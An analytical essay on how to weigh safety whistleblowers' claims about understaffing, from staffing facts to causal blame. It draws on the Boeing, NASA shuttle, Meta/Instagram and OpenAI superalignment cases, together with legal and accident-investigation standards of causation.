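# Staffing Facts and Causal Blame in Safety Whistleblower Cases

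## What kinds of claim do safety insiders make?

Organisations that build or run something dangerous usually employ people to keep it from hurting anyone. Aircraft factories have quality inspectors, space agencies have safety engineers, social media companies have teams that look for fraud and incitement, and companies developing advanced AI have researchers who study how their systems might misbehave. Sometimes one of these people, or a nearby colleague, tells a newspaper, a regulator or a legislature that the organisation denied this work the staff, money or computing power it needed (its safety resources). Such insiders tend both to report what happened inside the organisation and to blame the shortage for a harm. Anyone judging the account has to decide whether the report, if accurate, is a reason to believe that the shortage caused the harm.

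Well-known examples come from Meta, Boeing, NASA and the AI labs.

In 2019, Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), joined a 200-person team working against election interference, and she left in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents (Morris, 2021, *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare*). That October, she told senators that the company gave too few resources to its integrity work, Facebook's name for work against misinformation, abuse and other harms on its platforms. She included the counter-espionage and counterterrorism teams, whose "consistent understaffing" McFall (2021) reported in *Whistleblower says Facebook is a US 'national security issue'*.

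Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, warned his superiors in 2018 that the plant had too few mechanics, electricians and technicians, and he told a House committee the same in December 2019. In January 2019, Boeing inspectors and their union objected to a plan to remove inspections. *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, collects other insiders' accounts of lost parts and missing inspections.

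Roger Boisjoly and Robert Ebeling were engineers at Morton Thiokol, the NASA contractor that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In 1985 they wrote that the group working on the boosters' faulty seals lacked people and support. The shuttle Challenger broke up the following January. In April 2002, ten months before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, Richard Blomberg told Congress that the budget for keeping the shuttle safe was too small. He had just stepped down as chair of NASA's outside safety panel.

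The best-known case at an AI lab is that of Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, a group studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024) and that crucial research was getting "harder and harder" to do (Fortune, 2024). The shortage he described was mainly of computing power.

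### One sentence, several claims

In an invented example, an engineer who has left a safety team says, "They cut our team by half, ignored our warnings, and people were hurt because of it." This statement contains the following claims.

- "They cut our team by half" is a staffing fact: a claim about how many people, how much money or how much computing a safety function had, which records can confirm or refute. The word "fact" marks the type of claim. A staffing fact can be false.
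- "Ignored our warnings" reports an overruled objection: a warning or request that an insider made at the time and that a superior rejected or ignored.
- "People were hurt because of it" is a causal claim: a shortage of safety resources brought about a particular harm or made it worse.
- The engineer never quite says that half a team was too few for the job. That would be an adequacy judgement, and the listener has to supply it.
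- Had nobody come to harm yet, the engineer might have ended with "and people will be hurt". That is a forecast claim: the shortage will lead to a harm that has not yet happened.

The "it" at the end is ambiguous. Suppose the harm occurred because managers dismissed a correct warning. The same managers might have dismissed the same warning from a team twice the size, in which case the cut made no difference. Real statements often leave this open too.

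### Staffing facts

Payrolls, organisation charts, budgets, hiring requests and logs of computing use would settle most questions about staffing. Finance and personnel departments know the totals, a manager knows one team, and a junior employee may know little about anyone who didn't sit nearby. So an insider can give excellent evidence about the size of one group but poor evidence about the size of the company's whole effort.

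Companies seem to dispute how to count more often than they flatly deny a number. In January 2019 the machinists' union, citing a Boeing presentation, said a new quality plan would affect 451 inspection jobs that year and perhaps as many again in 2020. *The Seattle Times* put the inspection workforce at more than 3,000. Boeing's spokesman told GeekWire that he could not confirm employment figures, but that the company would move inspectors to other work and did not expect job losses. Both sides could be right, because moving 451 inspectors to defect prevention would leave fewer people inspecting without anyone losing a job.

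Facebook gave a similar answer about its Civic Integrity team. Haugen told the U.S. Senate that the company dissolved the team after the 2020 election, and a senator relayed the company's reply that it had distributed the team's duties. Comparing the hours people spent on election work before and after the change would test both descriptions in a way that the team's name on an organisation chart could not. Haugen also said that most of her own group of seven left the group within the same six weeks, about half a year after the reorganisation, which could be checked against personnel records.

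### Overruled objections

Here the best evidence is a dated document, together with some trace of what the recipient did about it. Boisjoly later recalled, in the Online Ethics Center's *Frustration with Lack of Management Support*, that the team working on the seals lacked resources from the beginning. His memo of 31 July 1985, which the Online Ethics Center also reproduces, is better evidence because he wrote it six months before the accident, so hindsight could not have shaped it. In it he called the team, then twelve days old, "essentially nonexistent" and asked for people to work on the problem full time. Ebeling's weekly report, which opened with the word "help!" and which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident printed as an exhibit, also predates the accident.

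Sometimes the overruling itself leaves evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reports that on the eve of the Challenger launch, the Thiokol engineer who normally signed the consent form refused, and a colleague signed instead.

Insiders who give a warning know that they gave it, but only their superior knows for certain what happened next, and denials mostly concern that. Pierson (2019) told the House committee in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* that he emailed the head of the 737 programme on 9 June 2018 and recommended shutting down the production line. He repeated the request at a meeting on 18 July and got the answer "We can't do that. I can't do that." The next day he put the conversation in writing. Boeing agreed that he had raised his concerns and had met the head of the programme. It said that executives had discussed the concerns in detail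 and taken appropriate steps, and that he had given no specifics about any defect.

In Pierson (2024), he says "They ignored my warnings". His earlier testimony is more complicated. It describes a meeting, several calls with Boeing's general counsel, and a written reply that the company's data gave no sign of hidden safety problems. "Ignored" is fair if it means that nobody did what he asked, but Boeing did answer him. The difference matters because managers often reject warnings, sometimes rightly. Boeing's complaint that his warnings lacked specifics also has some merit. Boisjoly named the joint and the seal that worried him, so an investigator could later check whether that part had failed. A warning about general disorder in a factory is much harder to match to an event.

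### Adequacy judgements

The adequacy judgement is the step people skip most often. It needs a standard as well as a number. Suppose the invented team was cut from 40 members to 20. If the task needed 15, the cut was harmless. If it needed 100, the team was already far too small at 40, and the cut may have changed little. The staffing fact is the same in both cases. Insiders often leave out the standard because the shortage seemed obvious to them.

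Companies also cite staffing numbers to defend themselves. Fortune (2021) reported that Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, answered the charges against the company by pointing to the "tens of thousands of people" it employed on safety and integrity. But Facebook was a very large platform, and this figure is no better an argument than "they cut our team by half" unless we also know how much work those people had to do.

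Workload is one possible standard. Haugen told the U.S. Senate that her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about, which is far more informative than a headcount. But the known workload depends partly on how many people are looking. Haugen said that a basic detection tool would have helped the team find many more cases, but being short of staff discouraged anyone from building one. An organisation that cuts its safety staff may therefore look safer on paper for a while. A Boeing inspector made a similar point to The Herald about falling defect counts: "The metrics show improved quality only because the defects aren't being identified."

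Overtime is harder to distort in this way because it reflects work that somebody has already noticed and has to do. Pierson said that planned overtime at Renton more than doubled in 2018 while the number of jobs behind schedule rose to over ten times its normal level. That is decent evidence that the factory had too few people for its production schedule. His further judgement that it had too few to build safe aeroplanes rested on his experience, in the Navy and in industry, of the mistakes tired crews make.

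In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, Blomberg stated the standard that spending should at least keep the shuttle's level of risk from rising over the years it was likely to fly. The panel judged current and proposed budgets "not sufficient" to meet that standard. Blomberg said the panel based this judgement on watching NASA cancel and postpone one planned improvement after another to pay for current flights, and had not reviewed the budget line by line. The machinists' union asked Boeing what standard it was using, and said in a statement to GeekWire that Boeing had not shared how it decided that a manufacturing process was stable enough to do without inspections.

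Safety insiders sometimes judge staffing by what the company could afford, when they should judge it by what the work required. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, a conversation transcribed by Hendrix (2022), Haugen dismissed the company's claim that it had no staff to spare, calling this "a chosen constraint" given its profits. She may well be right, and that bears on how much to blame the managers, but it doesn't show how many more people the work needed.

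Experienced practitioners and outside panels are better placed than most employees to judge whether resources are adequate, because they are more likely to know both the task and how other organisations handle it. A company that denies a claim of inadequacy will usually cite the resources it devoted to the problem or offer a different standard.

### Causal claims

Confirming a causal claim requires establishing each link between the shortage and the injury, and courts, accident investigators and epidemiologists have their own tests for this. Pierson suggested a long chain of causes for the two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. In his account, a shortage of workers led to overtime, overtime to fatigue, and fatigue to mistakes, one of which might have produced a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the device that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor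 sent false readings to flight-control software, which pushed the aircraft into a dive. Pierson had seen the early links himself, but he pieced together the later ones from public accident reports and claimed only that factory conditions "may have contributed".

Boeing called the link "completely unfounded" and said no investigating authority had found that production conditions played a part. The lack of such a finding matters less if no authority examined those conditions. Pierson says the US National Transportation Safety Board told him in August 2019 that his concerns fell outside its role in the investigations.

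Another kind of denial is to blame other causes. According to a summary by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, Facebook spokeswoman Lena Pietsch argued that political polarisation in the United States has deep, long-standing causes and that the platform plays a limited role.

What the insider blames also matters. When Haugen (2021) wrote in *Statement of Frances Haugen* that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy", she was blaming the products and the pursuit of profit. A reader could accept this and still not know whether more integrity staff would have helped. Her oral testimony to the U.S. Senate came closer to a claim about safety resources. She said that Facebook had not extended its integrity systems to most of the world's languages, covering only two of Ethiopia's six, and that this was causing ethnic violence there. This is a causal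 claim in the sense used here, and it is very ambitious.

Insiders are seldom the best witnesses on causation. Responding for Facebook, Pietsch said that Haugen had spent less than two years at the company, had no direct reports, had never attended a meeting with top executives and had testified more than six times to not working on the subject in question, as Fortune (2021) reported. Samidh Chakrabarti, the founder of Civic Integrity, replied that he had been there for over six years, had numerous reports and had attended many such meetings, and he defended her views on regulation and transparency, according to Vice. Pietsch's objections are irrelevant to Haugen's claims about the backlog on her own team. They matter more for her claims about the profitability of teenage users, since she told senators that she "did not work directly on that". Chakrabarti's seniority makes him a better witness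 to decisions at the top of the company, but not an authority on the causes of violence in Ethiopia.

### Forecast claims

Others can check the reasoning behind an insider's forecast when it is made, but they can confirm the forecast only later, by seeing whether a harm of the predicted kind occurred, by the predicted route and at roughly the predicted time. Technical experts are best placed to judge the route. Some forecasts are much easier to check than others. Boisjoly's memo named a component and a consequence, "loss of human life". Haugen, in the conversation that Hendrix transcribed, said 10 or 20 million lives were at stake over twenty years, depending on how Facebook's owners ran it in poorer countries. Her forecast has a number and a date, but it would be extremely hard to say in 2042 which deaths to count.

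The usual denial, that nothing has gone wrong so far, may be true without refuting the forecast. Blomberg conceded in advance that safety had not yet been compromised, and said he was not worried about the present flight or the next one. He feared that the margin of safety could be "eroded too far" without anyone being certain when it had happened.

After Columbia, Blomberg's forecast looked prescient, and NPR titled its 2003 programme *Prediction of Shuttle Problems Came True*. Blomberg told the programme that he had not expected a disaster so soon, which is a reason for caution. A disaster can follow a forecast without being caused by the shortage the forecaster had in mind. Blomberg was concerned about postponed upgrades, ageing ground equipment and disappearing skills. Anyone who says after a disaster that the forecast came true is making a causal claim, and needs evidence that the shortage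 contributed to the harm.

### From the report to the blame

The question is how much, if at all, confirming an insider's staffing facts and overruled objections supports their adequacy judgement, causal claim and forecast. It could support them by showing that the insider is careful. Someone who reported the headcount and the emails accurately may have been careful in their other claims too, at least about things they were in a position to see.

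Refuting a staffing fact also refutes any causal claim built on it, because a shortage that never existed can't have hurt anyone. Confirming the fact only leaves the causal claim possible, since it must still be shown that staffing was inadequate and that every later link in the causal chain holds. How strongly a confirmed shortage supports the causal claim depends partly on how many other teams were just as short of people and never had an accident, and those teams rarely make the news.

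## What does it take to show that thin staffing caused a harm?

A shortage of safety staff hurts people only through a chain of events. An organisation gives a safety function fewer people, less money or less computing power. Some safety work then goes undone, a fault that this work would have caught remains, and the fault injures someone. The shortage can be real even if the later steps did not follow from it. The remaining staff may have done the work anyway, or the work they dropped may have had nothing to do with the fault.

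The first link failed in the investigation of the collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter hit an airliner, killing 67 people. The next day, AirlineGeeks' *Abnormal Staffing Conditions in DCA Tower During Crash* (2025) relayed a leaked Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report that described staffing in the control tower as "not normal". One controller had been directing both helicopters and aeroplanes, which are usually two people's jobs. A year later, the chairwoman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its findings to Congress (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The tower was below its target staffing level, but enough controllers were at work that night to fill both positions, and the supervisor could have separated the two positions.

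A chain of causes may be less likely than not even when each link is likely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) paper *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) illustrates this with the example of a ship that runs aground. Suppose there is a 67% chance that the shift roster made the first mate tired, and a 67% chance that tiredness then led to the first mate's mistake. The chance that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as 45% (67% of 67%).

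Pierson's argument that a shortage of workers led to the 737 MAX crashes has five steps. If each step were 67% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would be about 14% likely to be right. That figure is too low, since Pierson saw the overtime himself, but it shows how quickly uncertainty adds up over several steps.

### What a court asks

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. To apply the test to staffing, a court imagines the same organisation with enough safety staff and everything else unchanged.

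The but-for test gives strange results when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. If two separately lit fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire is a but-for cause. Similarly, suppose a company's staff shortage meant that nobody tested a valve, and the manager had already decided to ignore any bad test result. More testers would have changed nothing, because the manager would have ignored a bad result. Nor would a more careful manager have helped, with no result to act on. Someone defending either failure can therefore point to the other.

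California uses the substantial-factor test in such cases, and jurors also used it in the 2026 Los Angeles case against Meta. The standard instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence restores the but-for test, and judges are told to omit it when independent causes were each enough to cause the harm. It is less clear that two failures to prevent a harm, like those over the valve, would count as independent "forces" in the way two fires do.

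Under the case law that the Judicial Council of California collects, even a very minor force counts as "substantial" if it did cause harm. The jury must still find it more likely than not that the force contributed to the harm, so the defendant wins if the probabilities are evenly balanced.

That requirement defeated a claim about missing security guards. In 1996 three men beat Marianne Saelzler, a Federal Express employee, and tried to rape her as she delivered a package to a 300-unit apartment complex near Los Angeles. The owners regularly used guards at night but only occasionally during the day, although police had advised them to hire daytime patrols. A security expert testified that daytime guards and working gates would have prevented the attack.

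In the California Supreme Court's *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), the owners did not dispute, for the purposes of their motion, that they might have breached a duty to provide more security, but they still won without a trial, by four votes to three. Nobody had caught the attackers, who might have been tenants with keys, so Saelzler could not show that guards would have stopped them. In this report's terms, she had a staffing fact, an overruled objection and a strong case that security was inadequate, but she lost on causation.

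In the California Supreme Court's *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400*, one dissenting judge wrote that the majority's approach "distorts the law of causation." Davies, in *Undercutting Premises Liability*, objected that the ruling eroded the balance between judge and jury. Plaintiffs have nonetheless lost similar cases since then. Horvitz & Levy's *Causation in personal injury case requires more than a bare assertion* (2023) describes one brought by people assaulted by other spectators at a football game.

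The California Supreme Court had been more favorable to the family in an earlier case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his five-year-old son had drowned in a motel pool that broke state law by having neither a lifeguard nor a sign saying there was none. Nobody saw how it happened. The judges unanimously ordered a new trial and shifted the burden of proof to the motel, which would have to show that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. They reasoned that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel should not benefit from having caused the lack of evidence.

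This reasoning is appealing for other safety jobs because inspectors and monitors write many of the records that an injured person would later need. But the facts in *Haft* were unusually favourable to the plaintiffs. A statute set the staffing standard, the motel had nobody on duty, and the evidence strongly suggested that a competent lifeguard would have saved the pair. In Saelzler's case, a lower court also tried to shift the burden to the owners, but the Supreme Court reversed it.

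### From more defects to this defect

In toxic substance cases, lawyers distinguish general causation, whether an exposure can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's harm. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for judges, explains that epidemiology mostly addresses general causation. The same distinction applies to staffing, since thin staffing can cause a type of harm without having caused the particular harm in dispute.

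The factory produces 1,000 defects a year, and its inspectors catch 80% of the defects they examine. At first they examine 95% of all defects, so they catch 760 and 240 escape. After a staff cut they examine only 80%, so they catch 640 and 360 escape. The cut made the products worse by letting through 120 more defects a year.

Suppose one of the 360 escaped defects injures a customer. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, the chance that it escaped because of the cut is 120/360, or one third, which falls short of "more likely than not". If each of the 360 defects injured a different person and they all sued, a court that applied this reasoning would reject every claim, including the 120 in which the cut did cause the injury.

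The general formula for the extra share is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of escapes after the cut divided by the rate before. Here RR is 360/240, or 1.5. For every 1.5 defects that escape after the cut, 1 would have escaped anyway and 0.5 is extra, so the extra share is 0.5/1.5, or one third. The share passes one half only when RR is above 2, which in this factory would require coverage to fall below 65%.

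Courts have used the same threshold for drugs and chemicals. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a legal blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who explained that a government agency may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a court requires a probability above 50%. A regulator could therefore reasonably order the factory to restore its inspections even though no injured customer could win on these numbers alone.

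Cutting inspectors does more damage, and the damage is easier to prove, when the inspectors are good at finding defects. If they caught 95% of the defects they examined, the same fall in coverage would raise escapes from about 98 to 240, and there would be a 59% chance that the cut caused any given one of those 240.

Records about the individual part can matter even more. The table covers the original factory, where inspectors catch 80%, on the assumption that the cut changed only how many defects they examined.

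| What the records show about the faulty part | Escapes that fit | Escapes due to the cut | Chance that the cut was to blame |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 360 | 120 | 33% |
| An inspector examined it and missed the defect | 160 | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody examined it | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| The cut removed its inspection | 150 | 120 | 80% |

The same cut can thus be a hopeless explanation or a strong one, depending on a single inspection record. (The zero is a little artificial, because in a real factory the remaining inspectors might hurry and miss more.)

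The formula also assumes that the cut never prevented an escape. It might have prevented some if mechanics took more care once they knew that nobody would check their work, or if managers moved the remaining inspectors to riskier jobs. Suppose the cut led to the discovery of 80 defects that would otherwise have escaped, and let through 200 that inspectors would otherwise have caught. Escapes still rise from 240 to 360, but the cut is responsible for 200 of the 360, or 56%. The formula therefore gives too low an answer when this assumption fails. If total escapes had risen after a reorganisation, a company that defended it by listing the defects it had prevented would strengthen the case of anyone harmed by a defect that escaped.

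Other errors can make the answer too high. The comparison is valid only if the two rates differ solely because of the cut, but factories often lose inspectors in the same year that they speed up production or change suppliers.

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for judges, says the doubling rule fails when an exposure brings forward a disease that the person would have developed later anyway. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) objects that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. That seems right if the data are detailed enough, but a factory with only yearly totals could not make that calculation.

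### Probable causes, contributing factors and findings

Accident investigators use the word "cause" differently from courts and from one another. An NTSB report contains findings, which are conclusions about anything the investigators examined, including things that made no difference. One finding is that the Washington tower had enough staff on the night of the accident. The probable cause is the Board's formal statement of why the accident happened. NTSB (2024) explains that Board members vote on the wording. Contributing factors come below the probable cause.

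NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* identifies the probable cause of the Washington collision as the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review such routes or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also lists further causes, including the high workload from combining the two control positions. The contributing factors include an unsustainable rate of arrivals and airline scheduling that "regularly strained" the tower's workforce.

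According to the Board, an insider would have been wrong to blame the crash on too few controllers in the tower that night. The insider could correctly have said that a single controller had too much to do. About 90 seconds before the collision, that controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, and he had earlier felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten. Homendy noted that separate staffing would have left him with seven aeroplanes and given a colleague the five helicopters. There was also some support for the claim that the airport had for years asked too much of its controllers.

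A staffing shortage that is missing from the probable cause may still have mattered. The NTSB says its safety recommendations may address deficiencies not directly related to the probable cause. The Air Current (2026) reports that the NTSB's probable-cause statements have often concentrated on the acts just before an accident, although the one on Boeing's 2024 door-plug accident also covered failures of training and oversight. *Safety in the Skies*, a study for the RAND Corporation (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), had already urged a broader statement of causation.

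Liability may be one reason for caution. The U.S. Code bars the Board's reports as evidence in damages suits, but the RAND study, as the ATSB quotes it, found that people on all sides treated the probable cause as a "roadmap to liability". It also found that the Board demanded more certainty in high-profile cases.

The NTSB judges a factor by its relation to the accident itself. Australia's ATSB wanted to find organisational problems, so it judges each link in the causal chain separately. *Investigation report terminology*, published by the ATSB, counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, another contributing factor would probably not have existed, where "probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%. The ship's roster could therefore qualify even if the chance that it led to the mistake was only 45%. The ATSB defends this method on the ground that findings about whole organisations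 are the most useful for preventing accidents but often the hardest to connect to one accident. That is a good reason for an investigator to use the method, but it will mislead a reader who takes "contributing factor" to mean "without this, the accident would probably not have happened".

A 2006 NASA manual, quoted by the ATSB, defines a contributing factor differently. Such a factor "may have contributed" to an outcome, but removing it would not by itself have prevented that outcome. The ATSB also has a category for other factors that increased risk, including some that probably played no part in the accident and some for which the evidence was too weak to tell. A staffing shortage could easily fall into either group.

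### Are root causes found or chosen?

Some safety researchers think these differences reveal a problem with the whole idea of discovering an accident's causes. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examines eight accident investigation manuals, each containing a model of how accidents happen and which factors matter. It concludes that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model. If the manual leaves out staffing, the report is unlikely to blame staffing.

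Every cause has earlier causes, and nothing in an accident identifies one of them as the root, so an investigation's findings depend partly on where the investigators stop. The ATSB describes two researchers who both worked link by link but required different levels of proof. Andrew Hopkins asked only whether each link was more likely than not, and he traced accidents in several industries to high-level organisational problems. Peter Ladkin, who required near certainty, seldom traced accidents back that far.

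Many causes can pass even a strict but-for test. The National Academies cite an official crash inquiry that found at least ten essential causes, and the accident would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Someone still has to decide which cause to treat as primary. Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)* reports that Robert Sumwalt, then a member of the NTSB, objected to one draft probable cause because it made the pilot's error primary. The Board adopted a statement that was not based on the crew's actions.

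A bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) goes further and says that causal reasoning is no longer "sufficient" for modern process plants because their parts interact in too many ways.

The argument is right about what investigators emphasize and omit, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt every causal finding. Investigators' choice of questions does not fully determine what they find. In Washington, a leaked report encouraged them to look hard at staffing, and they concluded that a shortage had not led to the combined positions. They could reach that conclusion because the question was narrow and there was evidence of who was on duty.

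Other counterfactuals can be tested in similar ways. The hypothetical factory could send inspectors back to a sample of the unexamined parts and count the defects. Studies of places with different staffing levels can measure the average effect of staffing. But the claim that "it would not have happened with twice the staff" can't be tested until someone specifies what the extra staff would have been doing and when. Saelzler's expert had specified this, but it still wasn't enough to show causation, because nobody knew who the attackers were or how they had got in.

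## Did Meta under-resource teen safety, and did that harm teenagers?

Frances Haugen's staffing claims were mostly about elections, espionage and neglected languages. She also said Facebook had dissolved its Civic Integrity team, but the company said it had redistributed the team's work, so the dispute was largely about wording. None of this shows how many people worked on teen safety. Better evidence comes from emails in which Facebook executives asked for more staff and did not get them.

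### The requests for staff

In April 2019 David Ginsberg, a Facebook executive, asked for 24 people to work on users' well-being. The answer was "not funded".

Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, tried again in August 2021, asking chief executive Mark Zuckerberg for 45 more employees to work on child safety, including bullying, harassment and self-harm. He called the existing work "understaffed and fragmented". According to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff*, senior executives Naomi Gleit, Chris Cox and Sheryl Sandberg backed the plan, but the company did not approve it. In November Clegg sent Zuckerberg a smaller request, noting that the original "was not funded". Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that she supported it but that budgets were a problem everywhere, "so no promise on what will happen".

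Outsiders rarely get better evidence than these emails. Meta gave them to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which released them before a hearing in January 2024, and Clegg wrote his first request before the press had published any of Haugen's documents. The emails show that senior people asked for staff and that the company refused, but not why it refused, because the committee released no reply from Zuckerberg. They also don't show whether Meta hired anyone after the November request.

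Meta usually responds by citing a much larger number. In his prepared testimony for the hearing, Zuckerberg said that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that the company had spent more than $20 billion on that work since 2016. But Facebook added more than 13,000 jobs in 2021, a 23% rise that implies a workforce of roughly 70,000 at year's end. Forty thousand would be more than half of that, so the safety figure almost certainly includes contractors, such as the people who review reported posts. Clegg could still have been right, because a total that broad could grow for years while the group working on self-harm stayed tiny.

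The 45 posts were about one in 290 of the jobs Facebook added that year, so the company could have afforded them. That makes the refusal look bad, but it doesn't show that the work needed 45 people, or that 45 would have been enough. Clegg's argument was also partly political. He wrote that politicians in several countries were "publicly and privately expressing concerns" about young people's mental health. An executive responsible for relations with governments might want a bigger team to show them, whether or not it made anyone safer.

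Even so, Clegg's word "understaffed" is a judgement that staffing was inadequate, and he had strong reason to avoid making it. Two months later, he publicly defended Facebook by citing the "tens of thousands of people" it employed on safety and integrity. His private view deserves more weight than his public one. It is fair to conclude that Meta knowingly gave this work fewer people than several of its top executives wanted, but nobody has shown how many would have been enough.

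### Does Instagram harm teenagers?

The best-known evidence comes from Facebook's own documents, which Haugen copied and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021. They included a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure covered only girls who had said they were already struggling with their body image, an important condition that the slide omitted. If 40% of the girls in a survey had such problems, for example, a third of them would be about 13% of all the girls surveyed.

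The survey recorded what girls believed Instagram had done to them, but a girl can't observe how she would have felt that year without it. She may still be right, and a company that hears this from so many customers has good reason to investigate. Facebook's defence has the same weakness, because it relied on the same research. The company pointed out that for 11 of the 12 problems on one slide, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse.

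Researchers can supply the missing comparison by paying some randomly chosen people to stop using the app. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports the largest such experiment, which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues ran with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 US election. They studied 15,585 Instagram users and 19,857 Facebook users, all adults. One group deactivated the app for six weeks, and the control group did so for only the first of those weeks. People who left Instagram for the full period scored 0.041 standard deviations better than the control group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Facebook scored 0.060 better.

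These effects are small. A gain of 0.041 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to a little above the 51st. In an exploratory analysis, women under 25 appeared to account for most of the Instagram effect. That is consistent with the worry about teenage girls, but exploratory results often fail to replicate, and the study included nobody under 18.

Meta had run a smaller study of its own in 2020, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. It became public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a court filing by school districts suing the company. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. A spokesman said the method was flawed, and staff had earlier suggested that negative news coverage of the company had influenced the participants.

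That objection has some merit. People know when they have quit an app, and if they expect to feel better, they may report that they do. But the objection applies to every experiment of this kind, including those Meta's defenders cite, and it is a reason to design a better study. Some of Meta's own researchers thought the result did show a causal effect on social comparison. Project Mercury is good evidence about how Meta treated unwelcome research, but weak evidence about teenagers on Instagram, because it tested a week away from Facebook.

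Two other studies examined people and harms closer to those at issue. Helen Thai, Christopher Davis and colleagues (2023) took 220 students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and asked half of them to limit social media to an hour a day. After three weeks, those students felt better about their appearance and weight than the others did. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. However, Facebook at the time had no infinite scroll and hardly any of the features that people now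 blame.

On the other side, a 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media is a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness, replied that he had mixed very short breaks with long ones. They say people who quit for a day or two often feel worse, possibly because of withdrawal, while those who quit for longer than a week tend to improve.

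The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions. Ferguson interprets his average as no effect, but it is about twice the Instagram effect that Allcott and colleagues detected with a far larger sample. Much of the disagreement is about whether effects this small matter and whether participants' expectations could have produced them.

A small average effect can also hide large harms to a minority. If leaving Instagram improved one person in twenty by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain would be 0.04. The experiments can't rule that out, and it would be a serious problem for a product with so many young users. The experiments may also understate the effect of a whole school leaving together, because someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay.

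Reviewers have mostly been cautious. The US National Academies concluded in a December 2023 report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt described and found no effects, or small and mixed ones. She added that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more. This possibility greatly weakens the evidence from surveys of how much time teenagers spend online, but affects the experiments much less because they assign participants at random.

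Instagram probably makes some young people's mental health worse, especially young women's, but the average effect is probably small. The evidence is thinnest for teenagers, the group at the centre of the dispute, because the large experiments recruited adults. These studies don't establish the separate and much bigger claim that Instagram caused the rise in teenage depression.

### What the courts decided

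A court hearing one person's case must decide specific causation, which is whether the product harmed that plaintiff. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide this for Instagram. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named in court as Kaley or KGM, blamed an addiction to social media that began in her childhood for making her mental health problems worse. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found negligence by Meta and by YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

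Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. The company says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." That would be a good reply to a claim that Instagram was the only cause, which the substantial-factor test did not require Kaley to prove.

The verdict is therefore a causal finding against Meta, so not all of the causal claims have failed. But it is one jury's judgement about one person, and an appeal is pending.

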